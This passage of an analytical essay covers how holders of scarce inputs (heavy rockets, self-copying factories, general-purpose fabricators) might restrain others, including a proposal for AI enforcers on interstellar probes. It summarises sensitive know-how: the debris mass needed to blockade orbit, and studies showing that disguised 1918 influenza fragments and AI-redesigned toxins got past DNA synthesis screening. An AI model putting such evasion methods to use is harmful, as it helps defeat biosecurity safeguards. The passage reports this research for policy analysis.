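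The United States and China would therefore be the main holders, and neither depends on the other for launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what their companies do in space, so either government could refuse a private cargo without any new institution. Neither could refuse the other's cargo, so control between them would have to rest on an agreement with mutual inspection, as with electricity. The small number of spacecraft at least makes inspection practical. BryceTech counted 4,544 in 2025, whereas factories make AI chips by the million.

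### The missile regime as a test

Governments have tried to limit the spread of rockets before, because a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. In 1987 seven industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group that now has 35 members. They agreed to a strong presumption against exporting any rocket that could carry 500 kilograms, about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. They also agreed not to export factories for making such rockets, and to decide case by case whether to export less sensitive parts. The regime is not a treaty. China is not a member but has promised to follow the regime's guidelines.

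The Missile Technology Control Regime's best-known success was against the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Argentina began the project in the early 1980s with Egypt and Iraq as partners, and European firms, mainly West German and Italian, supplied much of the technology. After 1987 the firms' governments tightened their controls. In 1988 American authorities arrested people trying to smuggle rocket materials to Egypt. Egypt withdrew, and Argentina cancelled the missile in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. The refusal of parts was only one reason for the cancellation. Argentina was also short of money, and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with Washington and firmer control over the air force, which ran the project.

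In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy Russian engines that burn liquid hydrogen, together with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992, and a year later Russia agreed to deliver only finished engines. India then built its own engine, which failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. The denial seems to have delayed India by about twenty years, but India could use the Russian engines in the meantime, so a state in more of a hurry might have needed less time. The engine was also a strange target for sanctions, because crews have to load liquid hydrogen shortly before launch, which makes it a poor choice for a missile, and India already had missiles.

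China had faced much broader restrictions. Global Times' *China’s Long March rockets carry forward historic grit for new space exploration* (2026) reports that China began developing its first satellite launcher in the 1960s, when other countries tightly restricted its access to key technology. The rocket flew in April 1970. State media tend to present this as a story of self-reliance and leave out the Soviet help of the 1950s, but the Long March family had flown 671 times by October 2026.

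This record suggests that denial can help end a poor country's half-hearted programme and delay a committed one by a decade or two. Heavy rockets are harder to build than the missiles the regime was meant to stop, which gives an advantage to those who already have them. But the states most likely to want heavy rockets are richer than Argentina was and already know how to reach orbit.

### Proposals for restraint in space

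In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney makes the most sweeping case for staying on Earth. He argues that the space age has already made catastrophe more likely, because its most important product is the ballistic missile, which travels through space to reach its target. He expects settling the solar system to increase the danger. In his view, people able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct them at it, and colonies would grow apart from Earth politically and perhaps biologically while being well placed to bombard it. He would give up colonization for the foreseeable future and use space for arms control, science and monitoring Earth's environment.

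Supporters of settlement reply that colonies would be insurance against a disaster on Earth. This is a good argument when the disaster stays on one planet, but *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* quotes Ord's objection that some dangers might spread everywhere. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If any settlement could set off such an event, 100 billion settled star systems would run as much risk in one century as a single system would in 100 billion centuries. The essay puts the probability that dangers of this kind exist anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day".

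MacAskill asks for much less than Deudney. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* he proposes delaying large-scale space settlement and resource extraction so that people can decide later what to do. Governments might ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of resources, or require many countries to approve each claim. The limits could be temporary, or take effect only if an agreed event occurred, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the Earth's economy. He also suggests that new space laws allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for missions that inspectors have verified as scientific.

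MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance. But he thinks the relevant officials don't discuss the subject seriously, presumably because they see rapid expansion as extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

He would have major new laws expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless governments renewed them. If AI made events move much faster, the laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

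An expiry date makes a rule easier to accept and a mistake easier to correct, but it also lets would-be claimants plan for the day the rule ends. If a ban on asteroid claims lasts 20 years and a heavy rocket takes ten to develop, a government can start building one halfway through the ban and have it ready when the ban ends. The holders would need to limit those preparations too, or make renewal likely enough that preparing looks like a waste of money.

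### Blocking launches with debris

In theory, a rival could stop even a state with its own rockets by filling low orbit with debris. Forethought examined this possibility in its December 2025 study, a self-described rough research note published to get feedback, so its numbers are guides to scale at best.

The study treats low orbit as a shell 1,000 kilometres thick with debris spread evenly through it. The expected number of mission-ending collisions on one trip through the shell is:

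E = n × σ × v × T

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time the rocket spends in the shell. The rocket's chance of getting through is e^(−E).

The study estimates n × v from the experience of satellites. A satellite that presents one square metre and cannot dodge would suffer a fatal hit about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second. The risk to a rocket is small because it crosses the shell in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. A rocket that presents 100 square metres and takes 500 seconds to cross can expect 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, fatal collisions, which is about one in two million launches.

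Accidental collisions alone would probably not stop a state from leaving Earth. If low orbit became crowded enough, each collision could produce fragments that caused further collisions, a runaway process called Kessler syndrome. In one of the study's very pessimistic cases, crossing low orbit becomes 500,000 times as dangerous as it is today. E is then 0.25, and about 78 per cent of rockets still get through. Operating satellites in low orbit would become very expensive or impossible, but a state could make up for the lost rockets by launching 28 per cent more.

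Forethought estimates that it would take around a million tons of debris to make conventional launches unworkable, even if all of it were at the most harmful sizes and altitudes and rockets had no better protection than now. The study's formulas then give an average of about seven fatal collisions per launch, so roughly one rocket in 900 would survive. All the objects now in orbit weigh just under 15,000 tons in total.

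A deliberate attacker could use less debris by launching only grains about a millimetre across. Assuming that every hit is fatal, the study gives E ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ × M, where M is the mass of debris in kilograms. At E = 10, a state would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of one success. By the formula, reaching that level takes about 59,000 tonnes of grains, or some 390 flights of a rocket carrying 150 tonnes. The study's own figures of 6,000 tons and 40 flights are too low because of a tenfold error in converting kilograms to tons. The formula also overstates the mass needed, because it uses the rocket's climbing speed of about 2 kilometres a second, whereas fragments would hit the rocket at nearer 10. Correcting the speed would cut the tonnage to about a fifth.

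Shielding weakens the threat because it reduces E, the expected number of fatal hits, and the chance of getting through falls exponentially as E rises. If a shield stops 99 of every 100 hits that would have been fatal, E falls from 10 to 0.1 and the chance of getting through rises from one in 22,000 to 90 per cent. The attacker then needs a hundred times as much debris to restore the blockade.

The International Space Station already uses such shields, called Whipple shields, in which a thin outer sheet shatters an incoming fragment and a thicker wall behind it absorbs the spray. At 10 kilometres a second, a solid aluminium wall would have to be about 4.6 centimetres thick to stop a one-centimetre fragment. With an outer sheet 20 centimetres in front, the wall can be less than a centimetre thick, and rocket tank walls are already about half a centimetre thick. Larger rockets also have less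 surface to protect for each tonne they carry. The study concludes that the escaping rockets would more likely than not prevail in the end, though it leaves open whether an attacker could design grains that don't shatter.

An attacker would also have to keep replacing the debris, because at an altitude of 500 kilometres drag brings down the most dangerous sizes within days to months. The debris would destroy satellites that verify arms-control agreements, including the attacker's own. Forethought finds it very implausible that the world would agree to close off space in this way during a period of reflection. It worries more about a party that first sends out its own self-sufficient craft and then shuts everyone else in, which would be the opposite of restraint. The study does not cover sabotage of launch sites or attacks on rockets as they climb, which it concedes might work far better.

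### The seed problem

Control over launches restrains only those who still need to launch. Suppose one rocket delivers 100 tonnes of machinery to the Moon, and the machinery can use local rock and sunlight to double its mass every year. After five years, it would have added more mass than the world launched in 2025. After twenty, its mass would be about 100 million tonnes. A launch embargo in the second year would come too late unless the machinery still needed parts from Earth. Whether it did would depend on its closure, the share of its own parts that it can make.

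Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a much larger version in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They imagine taking Mercury apart to surround the Sun with solar collectors, starting with one square kilometre. They assume the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, half of Mercury is usable, and turning raw material into working collectors takes five years.

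A rough calculation shows why the swarm grows so fast. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors yields about 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power can lift about 33 kilograms a second out of Mercury's gravity, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of Mercury, spread over a sphere around the Sun, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. At that thickness, 5 million tonnes makes about 1,300 square kilometres of collectors, so each five-year round multiplies the swarm more than a thousandfold. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the job would take 31 years, with most of the material leaving Mercury in the last four. About six hours of the Sun's full output would then be enough to send probes to every galaxy they could reach.

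At 4 kilograms per square metre, the first square kilometre would weigh 4,000 tonnes, about 1.4 times what the world launched in 2025. Launching it would take 40 flights of a rocket carrying 100 tonnes. The mining and manufacturing machines and the fuel to reach Mercury would add to that mass. The calculation shows what physics might allow. It leaves out most of the engineering, including the cost of refining the material, and nobody has built a machine that reproduces itself from rock.

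Even if growth were much slower, holders would still have little time to respond. For most of the 31 years, the project would look like a modest mine on a remote planet. By the time its purpose was obvious, its owner would control more energy than everyone on Earth combined, so holders would have to recognize the seed before it left.

That may be difficult, because a seed could look much like ordinary mining equipment. Detection would also depend on its size. Armstrong and Sandberg considered self-copying payloads from 500 tonnes down to 30 grams for the probes that would leave the finished swarm. Inspectors would easily notice 500 tonnes of machinery, but 30 grams could be hidden inside almost any satellite. While seeds are still large, holders could act like Bostrom's DNA providers, who would supply the product but keep the machine that makes it. They could allow mines that needed chips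 and precision parts from Earth, and refuse any cargo that would let a mine make its own.

### An enforcer on every probe

Holders who cannot prevent departures forever might instead control what departs. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a minimal code, which would forbid seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property.

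Distance is the main reason for putting the enforcer on board. If an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than fight a war to punish the aggressor. Punishment would also be useless against vacuum decay. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* reviews some alternatives. A central enforcer could hold most of the resources and defeat anyone who exceeded a fixed allowance, but it might itself become corrupt or cause the disaster. Neighbours could enforce the allowance on each other, but among billions of civilizations a few would eventually combine to break it.

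Under the nightwatchman proposal, the AI would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in its colony and monitor heavy industry, new AI systems and computing use. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried another copy of the AI. Otherwise the colonists could live as they liked, and could ask the AI to enforce contracts with distant partners. Legitimate authorities could send it changes to the code, although these would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

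Holders on Earth would therefore have to control only departures from the solar system, since the enforcers would control all later ones. But the holders would have to stop every probe that lacked an enforcer, because a single one could found any number of colonies without enforcers. They would also need to start before anyone had a working seed, because a probe built on an asteroid never passes through a launch site on Earth.

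Forethought suggests that probes may have to wait until people have reflected enough to choose the code, and perhaps until technology is near its limits, so that the designers know what dangers to guard against. The scheme itself therefore depends on something like the long reflection and on launch controls strong enough to protect it.

The paper raises serious objections to its own proposal. The code could last almost indefinitely, and the paper says it is good that no past government could fix its laws in that way. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let rogue colonies get around it. MacAskill's expiring laws offer little help, because an enforcer that switched itself off after 20 years would leave the colony free to do anything. The paper suggests switching the enforcers off once the expansion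 of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. That would contain a disaster in one galaxy, but it would not prevent suffering there.

A fault in a shared design would put every colony at risk at once. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design fails. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, then with one shared design there is a 1 per cent chance that every enforcer fails. With a hundred independent designs, it is practically impossible that all of them fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one does. Variety is therefore safer if a failure harms only one colony, and much more dangerous if a single colony could destroy the rest.

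Some people would also regard life under such a system as unfree, however rarely it intervened. Enforcers that shared one code and could not be overpowered would come very close to Bostrom's singleton, even without a capital or a ruler. The authors would not trust any present government with such surveillance, because a system that looks for superweapons can also look for dissidents. They expect people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits on what they enforce. Without such strong guarantees, they would probably oppose their own proposal.

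## General-purpose fabrication and the end of material scarcity

The holders of chips, refined metals or heavy rockets can restrain others only while the others cannot make these things themselves. They could do so with general-purpose fabrication, a production system that can make almost any product, including most or all of its own parts, from common materials. One proposed form, atomically precise manufacturing, would build products by positioning molecules, but it depends on machines that nobody has built. In the other, AI and robots would run ordinary mines and factories and use them to build more.

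### Building with molecules

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the first idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Notes of a conversation with him, published by Open Philanthropy (2015), describe arrays of nanoscale devices that guide the motion of reactive molecules, whereas chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. In Drexler's factory, tiny conveyors would carry each molecule to an arm, which would press it against the product at a chosen spot so that it bonded only there. Larger machines would join the resulting blocks into bigger ones.

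The speed of such a factory would depend on how many arms worked at once. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an arm that placed one atom a second would need more than a million billion years to build a gram of product. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a Drexler design for an arm of about 4 million atoms that would place a million atoms a second. It could process its own mass in 4 seconds. About 600 billion of these arms could make a gram a day, and together they would weigh only about 50 micrograms. This is why supporters expect such machinery to multiply fast. But Zyvex Labs, a company that set out to build an assembler, warns in a white paper that getting billions of arms to work together would take at least as much development as the arm itself.

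Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange in December 2003 (C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate*). Smalley had argued that an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction to control it, and that there is no room for that many "fingers" because the fingers are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied in an open letter, which the Foresight Institute hosts, that his assemblers would have no such fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) have none. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials that engineers want.

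Drexler was right that Smalley's objection about fingers didn't rule out molecular assemblers, since every living cell contains molecular machines that build to instructions. But those machines work in water, as Smalley pointed out, and nobody had shown that a dry machine could perform enough different reactions, with few enough errors, to build another machine. If one placement in six million goes wrong, an arm of 4 million atoms has only an even chance of coming out perfect. Ribosomes get about one amino acid in every few thousand wrong. Cells copy DNA far more accurately, with perhaps one error in a billion, but they have to proofread it several times. A good design might tolerate some misplaced atoms, though nobody knows how many.

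The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an independent review requested by Congress, points out that industry already relies on molecules to arrange themselves, for instance when a metal crystallizes or a membrane forms. The manufacturer sets the conditions but does not choose where each molecule goes. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the reviewers found the reliability of more ambitious systems very difficult to predict and could find no experiments to support a prediction. They neither endorsed nor dismissed the theoretical work, which they called "visionary engineering analysis," and recommended experiments to test it.

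Laboratories can now do parts of what a general molecular factory would do. IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials in 1989, and Australian physicists place single phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread and joins amino acids in the order it meets them. It takes about 12 hours to make each bond, while a bacterial ribosome makes 15 or 20 a second. Other groups fold DNA into designed shapes, some of which can assemble copies of themselves from pieces the researchers supply. None of these devices can make its own parts. Bacteria can, with atomic precision, but Zyvex Labs notes that they cannot build arbitrary three-dimensional structures. Estimates of when anyone could build a general molecular factory are therefore little more than guesses.

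### Industry that builds more of itself

Drexler's route may be unnecessary. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how physical production might accelerate in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which they think could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and industry using present physical technology could copy itself about once a year. In the last stage, molecular machinery might copy itself within days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set.

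*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) independently supports the yearly figure. Binder starts from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other, replaces the human workers with robots and computers, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Output would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years once he allows for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because new factories are of little use without workers to staff them.

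Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology beyond the AI itself, so his estimate is probably too low. But it covers an entire advanced economy, and a small country or a company might not grow as fast because it would have to buy most of its inputs from others. Growth would also be slower at first. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

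Weekly doubling rests on weaker evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points to duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than two days, and to a bacterium that can do so in under ten minutes. It also argues that engineers, unlike evolution, can accept a large short-term loss to build infrastructure for faster growth later. These examples show that fast copying is physically possible. But duckweed only has to copy itself, using nutrients already dissolved in a pond, while a factory that can make rockets and chips needs far more kinds of parts. Ordinary construction is also too slow for weekly doubling. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China even when money is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

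Robots have helped build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company FANUC was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with only 100 supervisors. Yet the world's output of robotic arms, about 570,000 in 2025, now doubles only about every eight years, according to Denain and Rivière. FANUC's robots did not mine ore or make chips, and they could not do most of the jobs that would have created more demand for them. Humanoid output is doubling every six months, but factories made only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing.

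Having many robots would not by itself free anyone from suppliers. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) calculates that the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 15 months, to equal the human population by 2050. It distinguishes growth in which conventional factories make the robots from growth in which robots reproduce the whole production chain. Only the second would end dependence on people who make the parts.

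*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), an economics paper, gives a reason to expect a long delay. Moravec's paradox is that many physical skills that are easy for people, such as grasping an object, are hard for machines. In the paper's worked example, computers automate a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical one after about 92, but this 80-year gap comes mostly from the chosen inputs. The example assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that the world's AI computing power grows by only 22 per cent a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of new AI chips recently has, the tasks would be automated after about 2.5 and 20 years, though growth may well slow before then.

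If machinery begins to copy itself, early action matters a great deal. One tonne of machinery becomes about a billion tonnes after 30 doublings, which takes 30 years at one doubling a year and 30 weeks at one a week. For comparison, the world makes a little under two billion tonnes of steel a year. Ten more doublings would bring the total to about a trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of everything people have built.

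| Doubling time | From 1 tonne to 1,000 tonnes | From 1,000 tonnes to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 years | 20 years |
| One month | 10 months | 20 months |
| One week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |

Suppose governments notice such a project at 1,000 tonnes and need a year to stop it. If it doubles every year, they stop it 19 years before it would reach a billion tonnes. If it doubles every month, they stop it eight months before that point, and if it doubles every week, they are 32 weeks too late.

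### Closure and the last imported part

All these growth rates assume that the system can get every part it needs. A system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make, and the lower it is, the more the system has to get from others. The mathematician John von Neumann noticed that supplying complicated parts can make self-reproduction trivial. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, gives the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Whoever supplies the unfinished robots can stop this "reproduction" at any time.

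The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Mining robots would dig soil, and the factory would extract the elements, form them into parts and assemble the parts into machines, including additions to the factory itself. To check closure, designers would ask whether the system could make every part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Each machine added to fill a gap may contain new parts that the system cannot yet make. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and making each kind requires, on average, half a new kind, the list grows by 500, then 250, and so on, and levels off at 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 of a new kind, the list levels off at 10,000, and if each requires one or more, it grows without limit.

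Since industry as a whole already makes its own machines, NASA's team concluded that the list of machines needed to make other machines must be finite, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient set could be. That size matters greatly for control. If the set must be as large as the American economy, only a few powers could do without suppliers, but if a few hundred tonnes of machines are enough, almost any state could.

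Materials also get harder to obtain as a factory approaches full closure. NASA's team calculated that a factory designed around 18 elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil to obtain everything in a kilogram of its own machinery, while one that used the 84 elements of American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms. Reaching 90 per cent closure would take only 2 to 14 kilograms. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts" because animals also need small amounts of substances that they cannot make.

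Freitas and Merkle cite Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as an example on Earth that came close to full closure for cars. It took in ore, coal and limestone, and made its own steel, glass and engines. But Ford's plantations in Brazil, which were supposed to supply the rubber, largely failed, so the complex still relied on outside suppliers for it.

A factory that makes 99 per cent of its own mass needs one tonne of imported parts for every 100 tonnes it builds. To grow to a billion tonnes, it would have to import 10 million tonnes. Those parts are the new chokepoint, because whoever supplies them can stop the growth.

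Stockpiles would help an outsider who owns a factory only up to a point. At 99 per cent closure, 1,000 tonnes of stored vitamin parts would be enough to build 100,000 tonnes of machinery, about 17 doublings from a single tonne. At 99.9 per cent, they would be enough for a million tonnes, only three or four doublings more. At 100 per cent the limit disappears. A holder can therefore keep considerable control while closure rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, then lose all of it when the factory can make the last part itself. The control may fail sooner, since 100,000 tonnes of versatile machinery may be enough for an irreversible step.

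Binder makes a similar calculation for labour. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. This is plausible when nobody is trying to stop the growth. A supplier that refuses to sell does more damage than a shortage of workers, because it can cut off inputs the factory already depends on.

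Robot makers face a mild version of this problem today. Denain and Rivière find that the world's entire supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison. But making reducers requires micrometre tolerances but not clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already expanding production. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, so reducers are a poor long-term chokepoint.

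Chips would be a much better input to control. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer who put microelectronics at "the top of everyone's list of 'vitamin parts'", the parts a self-copying machine must get from outside, because it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips. They estimate that a chipmaking machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as each product. At one chip a minute, it would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips, and it would still not have copied itself. An EUV lithography machine, with its 100,000 components, is among the last things a self-copying industry could make.

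An outsider could try to manage with worse chips. Motors, pumps and machine tools run well on decades-old processors, which simpler plants can make, but the AI that directs the work needs better ones. NASA's team considered running a lunar factory by remote control from Earth, which would leave the factory dependent on outside information even if it made all its own parts. Similarly, an outsider whose robots took instructions from AI in a foreign data centre would have to stop work if the data centre's owner cut the connection. Control of advanced chips could therefore outlast control of most other equipment. It would end when the self-copying industry could make adequate chips, or when the AI needed so few that a stockpile would be enough.

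Builders can also plan to depend on imports only temporarily. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues) proposes starting a lunar industry with simple equipment that cannot fully copy itself, then raising its closure over successive generations. Their model needs as little as 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years. An outsider on Earth could follow the same plan, buying ordinary tools at first and replacing each import in turn, and holders watching for a complete fabricator would see a series of ordinary factories.

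### What would remain scarce

The table takes the chokepoints in turn. Its entries for atomically precise manufacturing assume that the technology works roughly as Drexler expects.

| Supply | With AI-run industry | With atomically precise manufacturing | Still scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore processing | Any country with ore could build refineries, and AI could work out the missing know-how | Many products could use carbon and other common elements instead | Elements that a product cannot do without |
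| Leading-edge chips | Rivals could copy the equipment, but later than most other machinery | Machines could build circuits directly | Working designs, and time to test them |
| Energy equipment | Turbines, transformers and solar panels would be quick to make | Panels could be much thinner and cheaper | Fuel, sunlight, land and cooling |
| Heavy launch | Many more states could build large rockets | Rockets could be lighter and stronger | Propellant, and any way to hide a launch |

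Refining would probably stop being a chokepoint first. The main obstacles are cost and practical skill, and the governments that replaced nitrate and rubber overcame both with human chemists. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in the cost of minerals would hardly slow an automated economy. He expects a serious shortage only of oil. Industry could replace it with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, though at today's costs the doubling time would then be closer to two years.

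A nuclear weapon would still need uranium or plutonium, because chemistry cannot turn one element into another, however precisely a machine places atoms. But a state with general-purpose fabrication could build an enrichment plant without foreign suppliers, and export controls work mainly by denying it those suppliers. Inspectors would have to watch the uranium itself much more closely, and Groves had already found the ore too widespread to monopolize.

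Energy limits the pace as well as the size of growth. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used. If solar energy powered all production and went entirely into making more panels, their number would double in about eight months. For weekly doubling, a panel would have to recover its manufacturing energy in about ten days. In ten sunny days, a square metre of good panel yields some 12 kilowatt-hours. Making that panel and its share of the factory would have to take less energy than smelting a kilogram of aluminium does now. A leaf-thin panel might manage this, but today's glass and metal ones cannot. Waste heat would set a limit soon afterwards, because seven doublings would raise energy use to over a hundred times today's level.

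These limits give holders little they could refuse to sell, since most states have their own sunlight, common ores and land. Time also limits everyone without giving anyone control, because some tests and chemical processes take as long in a thousand factories as in one.

Designs are different, because an owner can keep them secret. A fabricator that can make any chip still needs a design for it, and chip designs run to billions of transistors. But a stolen design file is as easy to copy as a stolen AI model. In 2013 an American group put the plans for a 3D-printed pistol online. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US government had them taken down, and copies have circulated ever since. AI that can do the work of human engineers could also produce its own designs, and secrecy would then delay others only for as long as the redesign took.

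### Controlling the fabricator

If fabricators make everything else easy to obtain, holders could try to control the fabricators. Chris Phoenix and Drexler gave part of the argument for this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper about the fear that self-copying nanomachines might escape and consume the living world. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarizes the paper's message as being that systems that do not replicate themselves make molecular manufacturing simpler and more efficient. A desktop factory could be fixed in place, dependent on prepared chemicals and unable to evolve. It could still help make another factory on command, so production could grow exponentially without any machine that reproduces on its own. Phoenix and Drexler would forbid building anything that resembles a dangerous free-living replicator.

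*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a system with similar safeguards. Tiny robotic arms build more arms, so their number keeps doubling. The book calls the system "inherently safe" because the arms work only with parts, power and control signals from outside. In effect, its designers deliberately keep closure low, so growth stops if the supplier stops sending parts or instructions.

These protections are good against accidents but weaker against an owner who wants to do harm, as Phoenix and Drexler recognized. They thought weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more attractive to investors, and they considered military competition the greater danger. To restrain owners, a fabricator would have to reject dangerous designs, much as many photocopiers block copying of banknotes. Weapons would be harder to detect than banknotes because they don't carry a pattern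 put there for the machine to recognize, and an owner could order one as a hundred harmless-looking parts.

Companies that make DNA to order already face this problem. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, promise to check orders against a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers are. The group estimates that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Most countries do not legally require screening. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a revised version of this requirement within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline.

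The share of DNA synthesis capacity covered by screening is a poor measure of protection, because a malicious customer needs only one company to fill the order. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt tested 38 companies, with the FBI's approval, by ordering simply disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that were harmless on their own. Thirty-six companies shipped them. Even if each company independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 38 refused would be only about one in seven (0.95³⁸).

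Screening can be improved. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After its makers fixed it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. But the makers were working from a known list of dangerous proteins. Screening software in a general-purpose fabricator would have to judge every kind of machine, chemical and component, including things nobody had yet invented. AI might do this well by examining everything a customer had ordered over several years, but the system would then hold a great deal of information about what each person was making.

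When DNA screening fails, the harm may be terrible, but the failure does not spread by itself. A desktop DNA synthesizer without screening software cannot build another synthesizer, and it needs a steady supply of special chemicals that holders could still track. An unrestricted general-purpose fabricator, however, could make more unrestricted fabricators. If each made one copy a week, one machine would become about a million after 20 weeks, so holders would have to prevent the first unrestricted machine. If 10,000 restricted machines each had an independent 99.99 per cent chance of staying restricted for a year, the chance that all of them would stay restricted is about 37 per cent.

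Control could survive such a failure if every fabricator needed a part that no fabricator could make. The holders of that part would supply it only to machines they had inspected, and an unrestricted machine would stop when its stock ran out. Molecular fabricators seem unlikely to need such a part permanently, because their main advantage is that they can make nearly anything. Freitas and Merkle think these fabricators would not depend on chip plants, because an arm would be only about 50 times as massive as each of its parts. The part would have to be hard to analyse as well as hard to make, and control would last only until someone worked out how to make it.

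The holders could instead keep all the fabricators and sell only the products, as Bostrom proposed for DNA. They would then not have to guard machines in private hands, but the rest of the world would depend on them for much of what it used. Outsiders would have a strong reason to build their own fabricators, and if one succeeded, others would learn that it could be done.

With AI-run industry, the fabricator may be a network of mines, refineries and robot factories, each with ordinary uses, rather than a single machine that holders could restrict. Holders could easily find the network once it was large, but Binder argues that stopping such growth everywhere would be very hard. If the United States and China both agreed to forgo it, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and any country that went ahead would be vastly richer within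 a few years.

A lead would matter more as growth accelerated. With production doubling every year, Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the output. With weekly doubling, a two-month lead would mean about 400 times. Holders of unrestricted fabricators who used them but denied them to everyone else could soon outproduce the rest of the world, and no outsider could then make them share the machines or stop using them.

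## How the holders could stay united and be restrained themselves

Holders of a scarce input usually compete for sales and influence, so when one refuses a customer, another may take the sale. Once the holders have deprived everyone else of the means to resist, only other holders can restrain any one of them.

### Why rivals would refuse the same customer

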